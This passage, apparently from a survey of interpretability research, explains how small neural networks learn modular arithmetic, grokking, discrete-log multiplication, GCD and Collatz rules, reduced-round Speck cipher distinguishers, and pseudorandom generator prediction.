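| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Squaring | Cross-entropy, early in training | Very small; one frequency per neuron in the main theorems | Whole table |
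| *Sequential Group Composition* | Polynomial of degree k | Mean squared error | Vanishingly small | Every sequence |
| He and colleagues | Squaring | Approximate cross-entropy | Random directions with a small fixed scale | Whole table |
| Nanda and colleagues' transformer | ReLU, after attention | Cross-entropy with weight decay | Ordinary random weights | 30% of pairs |

Squaring is probably the least serious of these simplifications. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the effect of replacing ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, and fell to chance with the identity or the cube. This fits Wu and colleagues' point that only the absolute-value half of ReLU affects the answer.

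The result is less exact with ReLU, because neurons also learn multiples of their main frequency. In the input weights these were odd multiples, which also make up a square wave, so they may be related to the square-like waves that Swaroop found. Squaring networks are harder to train in practice, because a few neurons tend to grow much faster than the rest.

The missing attention and embedding layers matter more, because the number of frequencies seems to depend on them. Training on the whole table is also a large departure. It leaves no unseen pairs, so these theorems can't explain grokking.

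### Theories of why grokking happens

Nanda and colleagues had speculated that weight decay favours the general solution because memorising requires more weight with every example. Varma and colleagues turned this idea into predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given total size of its weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, but the general solution does not, so at some critical amount of data the two are equally efficient.

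The theory predicts two new effects. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorising and lose its accuracy on unseen pairs if it continues training on far fewer examples ("ungrokking"). A network trained on roughly the critical number of examples should reach middling accuracy ("semi-grokking"). Varma and colleagues observed both effects, and found ungrokking on many modular arithmetic and permutation tasks. Because nobody had reported these effects before, they support the theory better than another explanation of the familiar grokking curve would.

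The numbers fit the theory less well. A semi-grokking network reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but ungrokking networks kept the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, both should have needed the same number of examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

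*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the memorised solution in a network trained with weight decay on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. The network first learned training pairs that appeared in both orders, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3), while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It then memorised the single-order pairs too. It now scored about 70% on the test pairs, but only because it treated (a, b) and (b, a) identically, and it failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order.

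After memorisation, the weights were already waves with noise at other frequencies. In the next stage, the loss continued to push the weights up while weight decay removed the noise, and the test loss dropped sharply. After about 10,000 steps the loss had almost no further effect on the weights, and weight decay alone slowly removed the remaining noise. This account describes experiments and has not been proved, and He and colleagues still listed a rigorous account of grokking as an open problem in June 2026.

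Gromov's networks are also hard to explain with accounts based on weight decay, because they grokked under plain gradient descent without any. Their weights began to grow rather than shrink when generalisation started. Gromov suggested that once the training loss is low enough, learning the right features is the only way to reduce it further. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) studies the same squaring network and compares the jump in generalisation to an abrupt change of state in physics.

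Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose that weight decay spaces the embeddings evenly, and that the location of the training pairs in the table then limits the final accuracy. They track grokking by the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it follows the test loss closely. But there is no obvious reason for consecutive numbers to be special, because the network receives the numbers only as symbols, and multiplying every number by 2 modulo a prime rearranges the symbols while preserving every sum. At frequency 52, one of the key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network, consecutive numbers are about 166° apart, almost opposite each other on the circle.

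### Is a derivation a stronger explanation?

Researchers can use a derivation to answer questions that they can't answer from one set of trained weights. The margin argument shows why splitting a neuron between two frequencies is wasteful, and the formula for the order of learning predicts the effect of changing the encoding. Reading the weights shows which features a trained network has, but researchers would have to train and inspect another network to find out what a different design would learn.

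However, most of these derivations came after researchers had already found the answer by inspecting trained networks. Morwani and colleagues knew to look for single-frequency neurons because Nanda and colleagues had already seen them. Theorists can choose assumptions that yield a known result, so proving a familiar pattern is weaker evidence for a theory than correctly predicting a new one. The predictions of ungrokking and of the order of learning under a chosen encoding are therefore stronger evidence, as is Jeong and colleagues' calculation that $S_5$ needs 16 input dimensions.

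A derivation also can't confirm what a particular network has learned. Almost half of Wu and colleagues' permutation networks did not fit their description, in some cases because the neurons did not share a direction. The researchers had to examine the weights to discover this, because the theorem by He and colleagues doesn't determine how the neurons fit together for such groups.

The derivations explain the idealised networks better than inspection does, because they give reasons that inspection leaves out. They also explain part of what inspection found in the networks that people have reverse-engineered. A good next test would be to predict, before training, how many frequencies a transformer will use from its width, its weight decay and the share of pairs it is trained on.

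## Multiplication, common divisors and other less regular tasks

Researchers who looked for addition's Fourier pattern in networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime did not find it, although the nonzero numbers also form a group under multiplication. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embedding for addition was concentrated on a few frequencies, but the embedding for multiplication used every frequency about equally, mostly as cosines. The researchers did not try to derive a formula for what the network was doing.

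### Multiplication as addition of exponents

The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they return to 1. Every nonzero number is therefore a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For 4 × 5, the logarithms happen to be 4 and 5, which add up to 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. This matches ordinary multiplication, because 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7.

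Every prime p has at least one primitive root, a number whose powers modulo p run through all the nonzero residues. Multiplying nonzero residues modulo p is therefore the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Only 0 needs separate treatment, because it is not a power of the primitive root.

In 2024, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* used discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to write down exact weights for multiplication modulo a prime. The weights are the waves Gromov used for addition, with each number replaced by its logarithm, plus one neuron for 0, which has no logarithm. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on multiplication modulo 97, learned similar weights, whose periodic pattern appeared once the researchers sorted the entries by logarithm.

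Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, did the same for a transformer. The transformer had the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues' network, but it multiplied the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. The table compares results for the trained network in the two orders. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates.

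| | Ordinary order | Order of logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies for each prime. For the prime 113, the patterns appeared in about 80% of random seeds. Nguyen also wrote that earlier work, including *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had missed the pattern by using the ordinary transform. That is true of the work by Furuta and colleagues but not of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*.

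Putting the numbers in the wrong order can hide a simple pattern. Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to numbers whose logarithm is even and −1 to the rest. In order of logarithm, its responses alternate and form a single wave. In ordinary order modulo 7, its responses to the numbers 1 to 6 are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1. If it responds with 0 to the number 0, writing these responses as a sum of ordinary waves takes sines at all three available frequencies, each with amplitude 0.756. A classical result on Gauss sums shows that, for every prime, the cosine and sine of one logarithmic frequency together spread their energy equally over all the ordinary frequencies.

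A very orderly multiplication network should therefore produce a flat spectrum. The networks of Furuta and colleagues also had to represent 0. A special value at 0 alone, like the one-hot input for 0, requires a cosine at every frequency, which may be why the researchers saw mostly cosines.

A network can thus look unstructured because the analyst chose the wrong coordinates. But a flat spectrum can have other causes. Some of the addition networks in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also use every frequency, but each of their neurons has one main frequency. No neuron in Nguyen's network had a main frequency until Nguyen changed the order.

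The task fixes the ordering of the 112 numbers, apart from the choice of primitive root, and a different root would only rename the frequencies. Nguyen therefore did not search for an ordering that made the results look smooth, which might be possible for almost any list of that length. The evidence is limited because Nguyen did not ablate anything or measure how much of the logits the proposed formula explains. The embedding and the neurons fit the account well, but support for the later steps comes largely from the analogy with addition.

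An experiment by Furuta and colleagues also supports the analogy. They took a transformer that had learned addition, froze everything except the embedding and output matrices, and trained those on multiplication. The network generalised. It did not generalise when they instead froze the addition embedding and trained the rest, although it did with a frozen random embedding. These results fit the logarithm account, in which the two tasks need different lookup tables but the same mechanism for adding angles. The test isn't entirely reliable, because a frozen subtraction network failed even when they retrained it on subtraction.

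### Which operations can networks learn?

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* suggests that networks generalise on an operation modulo a prime if it has the form

$$h\big(g_1(a)+g_2(b)\big)$$

for some functions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$. In other words, the network can translate each input separately, add the results, and translate the sum into an answer. Multiplication of nonzero numbers fits, with logarithms for $g_1$ and $g_2$ and powers for $h$. So do $a^2+b^2$ and $(a+b)^3$, but $a^2+ab+b^2$ does not.

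Furuta and colleagues' results mostly agree. With 30% of the pairs for training, their transformers generalised on $a^2+b^2$ and $(a+b)^3$. They needed 80% for $a^2+ab+b^2$ and 90% for $a^3+ab$, and Fourier analysis of such operations showed no clear pattern. The form is therefore a better guide to how hard an operation is to learn than to whether it can be learned. It also applies to what networks learn in training rather than what they can represent, since *Grokking Modular Polynomials* describes a network that computes any polynomial, with one hand-built part to multiply out each term and another to add the terms.

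Exponentiation is even less like addition. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) studied it systematically. Nguyen reports a two-layer transformer that computes $a^b$ modulo 41 with 100% accuracy, but hasn't yet worked out how it does so.

### Multiplication without inverses

If the modulus is not prime, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. The scoring rule that Chughtai and colleagues proposed multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer, so it does not work here, because the candidate 12 has no inverse.

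Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, repair the rule by applying it separately within classes of numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, one class contains 3, 6, 9 and 12, whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3. Multiplying any of these by 6 leaves it unchanged modulo 15, so 6 acts as the identity. Since 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves remainder 6, the number 3 acts as the inverse of 12. To score 12 as a candidate answer to 4 × 3, the network could therefore multiply the product by 3 and check whether the result is 6.

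This works because multiplication modulo 15 is equivalent to two multiplications, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. Every number in this class is 0 modulo 3, so only its remainder modulo 5 matters, and the nonzero remainders modulo 5 form a group. The local identity, 6, is the member of the class with remainder 1 modulo 5.

Chen and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The numbers fall into eight classes, one of which contains only 0. In the larger classes, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the embedding once the researchers had arranged the numbers according to the group structure. Classes that share a factor also appeared to reuse its frequencies. Chen and colleagues then tested how well the local scoring rule predicted the logits:

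| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the class | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | not analysed | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | not analysed | 99.4% |

The highest figure is the least impressive, because the formula has only one difference to predict in a class of two numbers. The lowest is for the 80 numbers that have inverses, where the original rule for groups should work without extension. Something other than missing inverses must therefore cause much of the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest distorted waves or corrections for particular classes.

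The figures also cover only the candidates in the correct class, so they don't show how the network rejects the other classes, which is the new part of the problem. Chen and colleagues think attention does this. In one of the four heads, attention varied in blocks that matched the classes, while the other three showed finer patterns within those blocks. This is suggestive, but they acknowledge that all their evidence is correlational, and they did not reconstruct how the hidden layer multiplies.

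The account also covers only square-free moduli (those not divisible by any square greater than 1), which make up about 61% of whole numbers. Modulo 9, for example, 3 × 3 = 0, so the class containing 3 and 6 has no local identity.

### Looking up a number before adding it

A task can also become less regular when the network has to find the numbers before adding them. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19, where the answer is 36 modulo 59. There were 12 variables, and either or both of the numbers to be added could be a variable.

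The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs in every form. If 1 + 3 was excluded, so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. Some variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign during training. The network correctly answered 99.4% of test questions with excluded number pairs and 99.6% of test questions with variables in new positions.

The lookup takes two steps of attention. In the first layer, attention copies the name of each variable to the number assigned to it, and copies the names of the variables in the sum to the equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers with matching names. If the sum already contains a number, the equals sign attends to it directly. In either case, the final hidden layer receives almost exactly the sum of the two numbers' transformed embeddings and adds the numbers using the usual Fourier features.

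To check this, Exoo and colleagues removed the lookup and passed each pair of transformed embeddings directly to the hidden layer. This part alone got 99.94% of all pairs right. That is good evidence that the network has one part for addition and uses it regardless of how it receives the numbers, which explains how it can solve combinations it never saw.

The network first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. Accuracy on sums with variables then rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the attention patterns for the lookup formed. The network still failed when the variable b appeared in a position withheld from training, and learned to handle this case only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run showed the same jumps at different times, with a different variable causing the late failure, but Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in only one run.

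### Rules inferred from outputs

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) treated his networks as black boxes and looked for rules that predict their answers, whereas the studies above all look inside the network. He trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base.

In base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs, although it could correctly identify only 13 of the first 100 possible greatest common divisors. Its accuracy was high because small divisors are so common. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1.

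Three rules describe the predictions. The network gives the same answer for almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. The divisors it gets right are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. When the correct answer is any other number, the network answers with the largest of these products that divides that number. For example, it answers 5 when the correct answer is 15, and 1 when the correct answer is 7. The probability that two random numbers have greatest common divisor k is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, and summing this over the products gives a predicted accuracy of 84.3%.

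The list makes sense because, in base 10, whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or their powers depends only on its last digits. In base 2, the network only learned powers of 2. With larger bases and longer training, some networks also learned small primes that don't divide the base. One network in base 1000 made no visible progress for 100 epochs, then went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on the divisor 3 within five epochs. Charton concludes that the networks use a kind of sieve, adding one prime or prime power at a time, rather than Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which uses repeated division.

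When Charton made all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data, the base-10 network still grouped pairs as before, but its answer for each group kept changing. For pairs that shared no factor of 2 or 5, it answered 1 at one epoch, 19 at the next and 73 at the one after. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. In the original data, the smallest divisor in each group was also the most common, so the network could have been choosing either the largest divisor it could recognise or the most frequent answer for the group. The new results favour the second explanation.

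Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same approach to a harder task based on the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd one by (3n + 1)/2. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until it is odd again. From 13, the sequence is 13, 20, 10, 5, so the answer is 5. If the odd rule applies k times and the halving k′ times, the answer is

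$$\frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}$$

The hard part is finding k and k′. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, and every number whose binary form ends in 1101 has k = 1 and k′ = 2.

They trained one network for each base from 2 to 57 on numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 to 25% in base 3, but all the networks learned in the same order, one binary ending at a time, starting with those for which k + k′ is smallest. For any given ending, a network typically got either over 95% of the numbers right or less than 1%. The base-3 network had learned only the case k = k′ = 1, which covers exactly a quarter of odd numbers.

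The errors were just as regular. The correct answer is always odd, yet a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even, too many for random mistakes. In most of these cases, the network had halved too few times, so its answer was exactly 2, 4 or 8 times too large. For example, a network that had learned only k′ = 1 would output 10 for 13 instead of 5. Across the networks, over 90% of failures were correct calculations with the wrong k or k′.

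Charton and Narayanan say that this gives "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models", but it leaves an essential step unexplained. The networks must find the number's binary ending, and in an odd base no single digit determines whether a number is odd or even. They write that how networks using odd bases find the ending "remains a mystery". To test whether the networks first convert the number to binary, they trained other networks to convert between bases. These succeeded only when one base was a multiple of the other, which makes full conversion unlikely. However, the Collatz networks need only the last few binary digits, which might be easier to find.

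Even without access to the weights, researchers can use such rules to predict what a network will do on new inputs of the same kind and to rule out any method that would make different mistakes. Euclid's algorithm, for instance, gives no reason to answer 5 when the greatest common divisor is 15. But the rules don't identify the parts of the network that produce the answers, and a sample of 100,000 inputs can miss rare exceptions. This approach also depends on the network making mistakes. Nguyen's multiplication network answered every test pair correctly, so its predictions alone could not have revealed whether it used logarithms.

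## Ciphers and pseudorandom number generators

Ciphers and pseudorandom number generators follow exact rules, but their designers want the outputs to look random. Any pattern a network finds in these outputs is one the designers failed to remove. Researchers know the rule, as they do for modular addition, but often don't know what a network could have learned from it.

### How a difference spreads through a cipher

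A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block of bits into a ciphertext of the same length. It does this by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round. Speck32/64, a cipher from the US National Security Agency, has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Each round takes the left and right halves of the block, L and R, and computes new halves:

$$L'=\big((L\ggg 7)+R\big)\oplus k,\qquad R'=(R\lll 2)\oplus L'$$

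The operators ⋙ and ⋘ rotate the bits right and left, respectively, and bits pushed off one end return at the other. The addition is modulo $2^{16}$, and k is a 16-bit number derived from the key. The operator ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts two blocks that differ in a few chosen bits and follows the difference through the rounds. Rotations only move the differing bits. The key doesn't change the difference, because it flips the same bits in both blocks. Addition is the unpredictable step, because a changed bit can cause a carry. In binary, changing 2 + 4 to 2 + 5 changes the sum from 0110 to 0111, a difference of one bit. Changing 3 + 4 to 3 + 5 changes the sum from 0111 to 1000, a difference of four bits.

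Benamira, Gerault and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, calculated the most likely path through five rounds from one particular single-bit difference:

| Rounds completed | Bits that differ | Probability of this path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 10 | 1/128 |
| 5 | 11 | 1/8,192 |

Two random 32-bit blocks have any particular difference with a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. After five rounds of encryption, some differences are far more common than that, but this bias fades with every further round.

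### A network that beat the classical method

Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, presented a neural distinguisher, a network that tells a cipher's outputs from random data. The network receives two ciphertexts produced with a reduced number of rounds, but no key. It has to tell real pairs, whose plaintexts had the single-bit difference described above, from random pairs, whose plaintexts were unrelated. Each kind made up half of the ten million training examples.

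The classical method uses a table with the probability of every possible output difference. It labels a pair as real if its difference is more likely than it would be in random data. The network did better, although its lead at eight rounds was tiny:

| Rounds | Classical table | Network | Network on masked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
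| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 50.7% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so neither method is close to breaking the full 22-round cipher. Gohr did use the network to improve a key-recovery attack on an 11-round version.

The last column comes from a test of whether the network relies only on the difference between the ciphertexts. Gohr took real pairs and masked some of them by XORing both ciphertexts with the same random 32 bits. This leaves the difference unchanged, so a method that used only the difference could not tell masked pairs from unmasked ones. The network could distinguish them without retraining, but it failed when the mask's two 16-bit halves were identical.

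The second result is a useful clue. By the formula for R′, the XOR of a ciphertext's two halves equals the previous round's right half rotated by two places, so anyone can undo this part of the last round without the key. A mask that applies the same 16 bits to both halves cancels out of this XOR, while an ordinary random mask scrambles it.

### What the network uses besides the output difference

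Benamira and colleagues trained new networks on the ciphertext difference alone. These networks reached accuracies of 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% for five, six and seven rounds, slightly below the classical table. The advantage of Gohr's network over the table must therefore have come from the ciphertexts themselves.

To find out how, Benamira and colleagues collected real five-round pairs that the network had scored as almost certainly real. They took the 1,000 most common output differences among these pairs and generated random pairs with the same differences. The network typically classified only about 75% of the random pairs as real, so the output difference alone did not determine its answer. The researchers had kept the keys, so they also decrypted the original pairs by one or two rounds and recorded the differences there. When they generated new pairs with these earlier differences and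 encrypted them to round five, the network classified 99–100% as real for almost every difference.

They narrowed this down to 12 of the 32 bits of the difference after round three. About 88% of real pairs have the expected values in all 12 bits, compared with 1 in 4,096 random pairs. The real pairs that fit this pattern made up 87.1% of all real pairs, and the network accepted 99.3% of them. It accepted 90.4% of all real pairs, so the pattern covers nearly everything the network recognised. The account is less complete for six rounds, where a similar pattern after round four covers 49.6% of real pairs but the network accepted 72.4%.

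The network may be able to infer some bits from earlier rounds, although it has no key and so can't decrypt anything. Benamira and colleagues retrained a network of the same type to judge, from the outputs of round five, whether a pair had matched the pattern at round three. It was right 96.6% of the time.

They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. For each pair, it tries all 4,096 values of the relevant key bits and uses each to partly decrypt the last round. It uses a table made from ten million real pairs to look up how common each resulting difference is, then averages the results. If the average is higher than for random data, it labels the pair as real. Its accuracy was 93.0% for five rounds, 78.8% for six and 60.3% for seven. This matched the network at five and six rounds and was 1.3 percentage points lower at seven.

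This showed that differences one round earlier are enough to explain most of the network's accuracy, but it did not identify exactly what the network gained from the ciphertexts. Benamira and colleagues suggested differential-linear cryptanalysis as an explanation, a known technique that combines differences with simple XOR relations between bits. Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* that the ordinary form of this technique can't explain why the network outperforms the classical table, because the technique's statistics follow from the complete table.

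They traced the lead to the XOR of the two halves, which reveals one of the two numbers the last round adds. Suppose the two encryptions agree in this number but differ in the lowest bit of the other, hidden number. If the known number ends in 1, the changed bit causes a carry in exactly one of the two additions, and the difference spreads to the next bit. If it ends in 0, neither addition produces a carry there. The classical table averages over both cases and gives each outcome a probability of one half, but a distinguisher that uses the known number can replace the half with 1 or 0. It must still estimate the difference in the hidden number, which is partly predictable for real pairs.

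Bao and colleagues worked out such rules for longer chains of carries and used them to build two distinguishers. The faster one adjusts the classical table when a few rules apply, while the slower one works through every possible difference in the hidden number.

| Rounds | Gohr's network | Bao and colleagues, faster | Bao and colleagues, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
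| 7 | 61.6% | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% | 51.9% |

The slower distinguisher beats the network at every number of rounds, so no unknown weakness in the cipher is needed to explain the network's performance. Applying the faster distinguisher's rules to the network's scores didn't improve them, which suggests that the network already uses these rules or something equivalent.

Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) also concluded that the networks use the XOR of the two halves. When they redesigned the input and the network around this XOR, accuracy stayed high with as little as one sixteenth of the parameters.

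The extra information depends on the cipher. On a miniature version of AES, a widely used cipher, Benamira and colleagues found that the network's scores seemed to depend only on the output difference. A table of differences did slightly better than the network, with 62.3% against 61.0%.

### Taking the network apart

Benamira and colleagues also tried to replace Gohr's network one part at a time. They expressed the first layer's 32 filters as logical formulas. Eight filters were empty, and the others computed simple combinations of the inputs. These results fitted their conjecture that the layer extracts both the XOR of each ciphertext's two halves and the difference between the two ciphertexts' left halves.

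They replaced the middle layers with about 150 tables. Each table uses only 16 or 18 bits of the transformed input and gives the probability that a pair with those bits is real. A set of decision trees then combines the probabilities. This version scored 92.3% for five rounds and 77.9% for six, and it gave the same answer as a neural network on 97.5% and 93.1% of pairs, respectively.

Benamira and colleagues wrote that this result "allows a full interpretability of the distinguisher", which overstates the result. They chose the bits for each table by measuring which inputs most affected the trained network, so they still needed the network to build its replacement. They also didn't show that the middle layers contain anything like these tables.

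Pruning could make that easier to check. Băcuieți, Batina and Picek (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks Aiding Cryptanalysis*, removed about 90% of the weights from Gohr's deepest network and retrained the rest without losing accuracy on average. They then removed 53 of the 96 channels (filter outputs) and 82 of the 128 neurons from a version with a single block of middle layers. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 91.5% for five rounds and 77.0% for six. They also tried to measure the importance of each input bit with LIME, a general-purpose method for explaining predictions, but concluded that they needed a stronger tool.

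Few researchers have tried to explain these networks. In *SoK*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 49 peer-reviewed papers that followed Gohr's and found that only a handful tried to explain what the networks learn. They also found severe methodological problems in some of the 49. In an updated survey, Gerault and colleagues counted 71 papers on neural distinguishers by February 2025.

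### Predicting a pseudorandom sequence

A linear congruential generator produces each number from the previous one by multiplying by a, adding c and taking the remainder modulo m:

$$x_{t+1}=(ax_t+c)\bmod m$$

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the number 1 is followed by 8. The next number is 11, because 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves remainder 11. The sequence looks irregular at first:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
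|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 | 1001 |

In binary, the last digit alternates between 1 and 0, the last two digits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. The next number therefore has the same last two digits as the number four places before it. That earlier number also makes the other digits easier to predict, because each number in this example is 4 more than the one four places earlier, modulo 16.

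The same holds whenever m is a power of 2 and the generator runs through all m numbers before repeating. Taking r steps at once gives another linear congruential generator:

$$x_{t+r}=\big(a^r x_t+c(1+a+\dots+a^{r-1})\big)\bmod m$$

If r is $2^k$, the last k binary digits stay the same, and the remaining digits repeat sooner than in the original sequence.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. The test sequences used values of a and c that had not appeared in training, so the networks had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. When the modulus was always 2,048, one layer with one attention head was enough.

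This small network uses the shortcut described above. It receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, but its embedding groups the numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of 2, which amounts to reading their binary digits. To predict a number, the network attends to the position whose distance back is the largest power of 2 that fits in the sequence so far, and less strongly to the position half as far back. Accuracy therefore jumps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, as the network gets more binary digits right.

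Tao and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to all but the most strongly attended position. The network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Keeping the two strongest positions improved the copying but did not restore the network's ability to predict the high digits, so it must get these from the positions it attends to more weakly. Each hidden neuron then responds to a regularly spaced set of possible answers, and the neurons' contributions add up at the right one. This resembles the way waves of different frequencies single out the answer in modular addition.

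For a modulus such as $7{,}776 = 2^5\times3^5$, the network represents numbers by their digits in base 2 and base 3. In general, it factors the modulus into prime powers, as in the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem.

### When the modulus is unknown

Transformers needed at least three layers to predict sequences with a modulus that was not in the training data. Tao and colleagues examined a four-layer transformer trained on many moduli. Different attention heads in its first layer group numbers by their remainders when divided by different small numbers. When the researchers disabled the head associated with 7, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits for the modulus 2,352, which is divisible by 49. Its predictions of the other digits got worse but stayed above chance.

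Another head attends to the largest number seen so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. The researchers replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with the same a and c but a modulus of 1,024 instead of 2,048. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads never had this effect, which is good evidence that this head supplies the estimate.

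The network's estimate of the modulus doesn't have to be exact. In one example, the estimate based on the largest number was about 2,033. The network was already copying the last five binary digits, which suggests that the modulus is a multiple of 32, and the nearest multiple is 2,048, the true modulus. Tao and colleagues argue that the network could correct its estimate this way, but they didn't locate the correction in the weights. They also say it "remains unclear" how the network computes the higher digits.

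The networks first learned to copy from sequences short enough to repeat within the context, and only later grokked the longer ones. Their accuracy on unseen moduli rose at the same time as their accuracy on these longer sequences. Networks trained only on the short sequences never generalised. Training only on the long ones removed the delay.

### Generators that hide their state

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the Python library NumPy. These run a linear congruential generator internally but shift, XOR, rotate and truncate its numbers before outputting them. When the internal numbers had 16 bits and the outputs had 8, transformers trained on one type of generator predicted the next output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs, again for unseen values of a and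 c. In a simpler test, where the generator output only the top bit of each internal number, a transformer reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

The context needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 outputs for a modulus of $2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $2^{22}$. NumPy's generator has a modulus of $2^{128}$, so if the trend continued that far, a transformer would need about $9 \times 10^{18}$ outputs in its context.

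Tao and Barkeshli found an unexpected structure in the embedding. The direction with the most variation tracks the number of 0s in an output, and the next tracks the number of separate runs of 0s, treating the bits as a circle. For example, 00001111 and 00111100 fall into the same cluster. This makes sense because the generator rotates its output by a hidden amount, which changes neither number.

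The same structure appeared at larger moduli, which may be why starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus helped so much. At a modulus of $2^{20}$, a network trained from scratch reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th output within the training budget. But the clusters show only how the network represents the outputs, and Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of its computation to future work.

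### Rebuilding the result and tracing the computation

These studies use two standards of explanation. One is to match a network's performance with a method built by hand, and the other is to follow the computation through the network itself. No study fully meets both:

| Study | Matched the performance by hand | Traced the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Benamira and colleagues | Yes for 5 and 6 rounds, nearly for 7 | First layer only |
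| Bao and colleagues | Yes, and slightly exceeded it | No |
| Băcuieți and colleagues | No | No, but made the network smaller |
| Tao and colleagues, known modulus | No | Mostly |
| Tao and colleagues, unseen modulus | No | Partly |
| Tao and Barkeshli | No | Embedding only |

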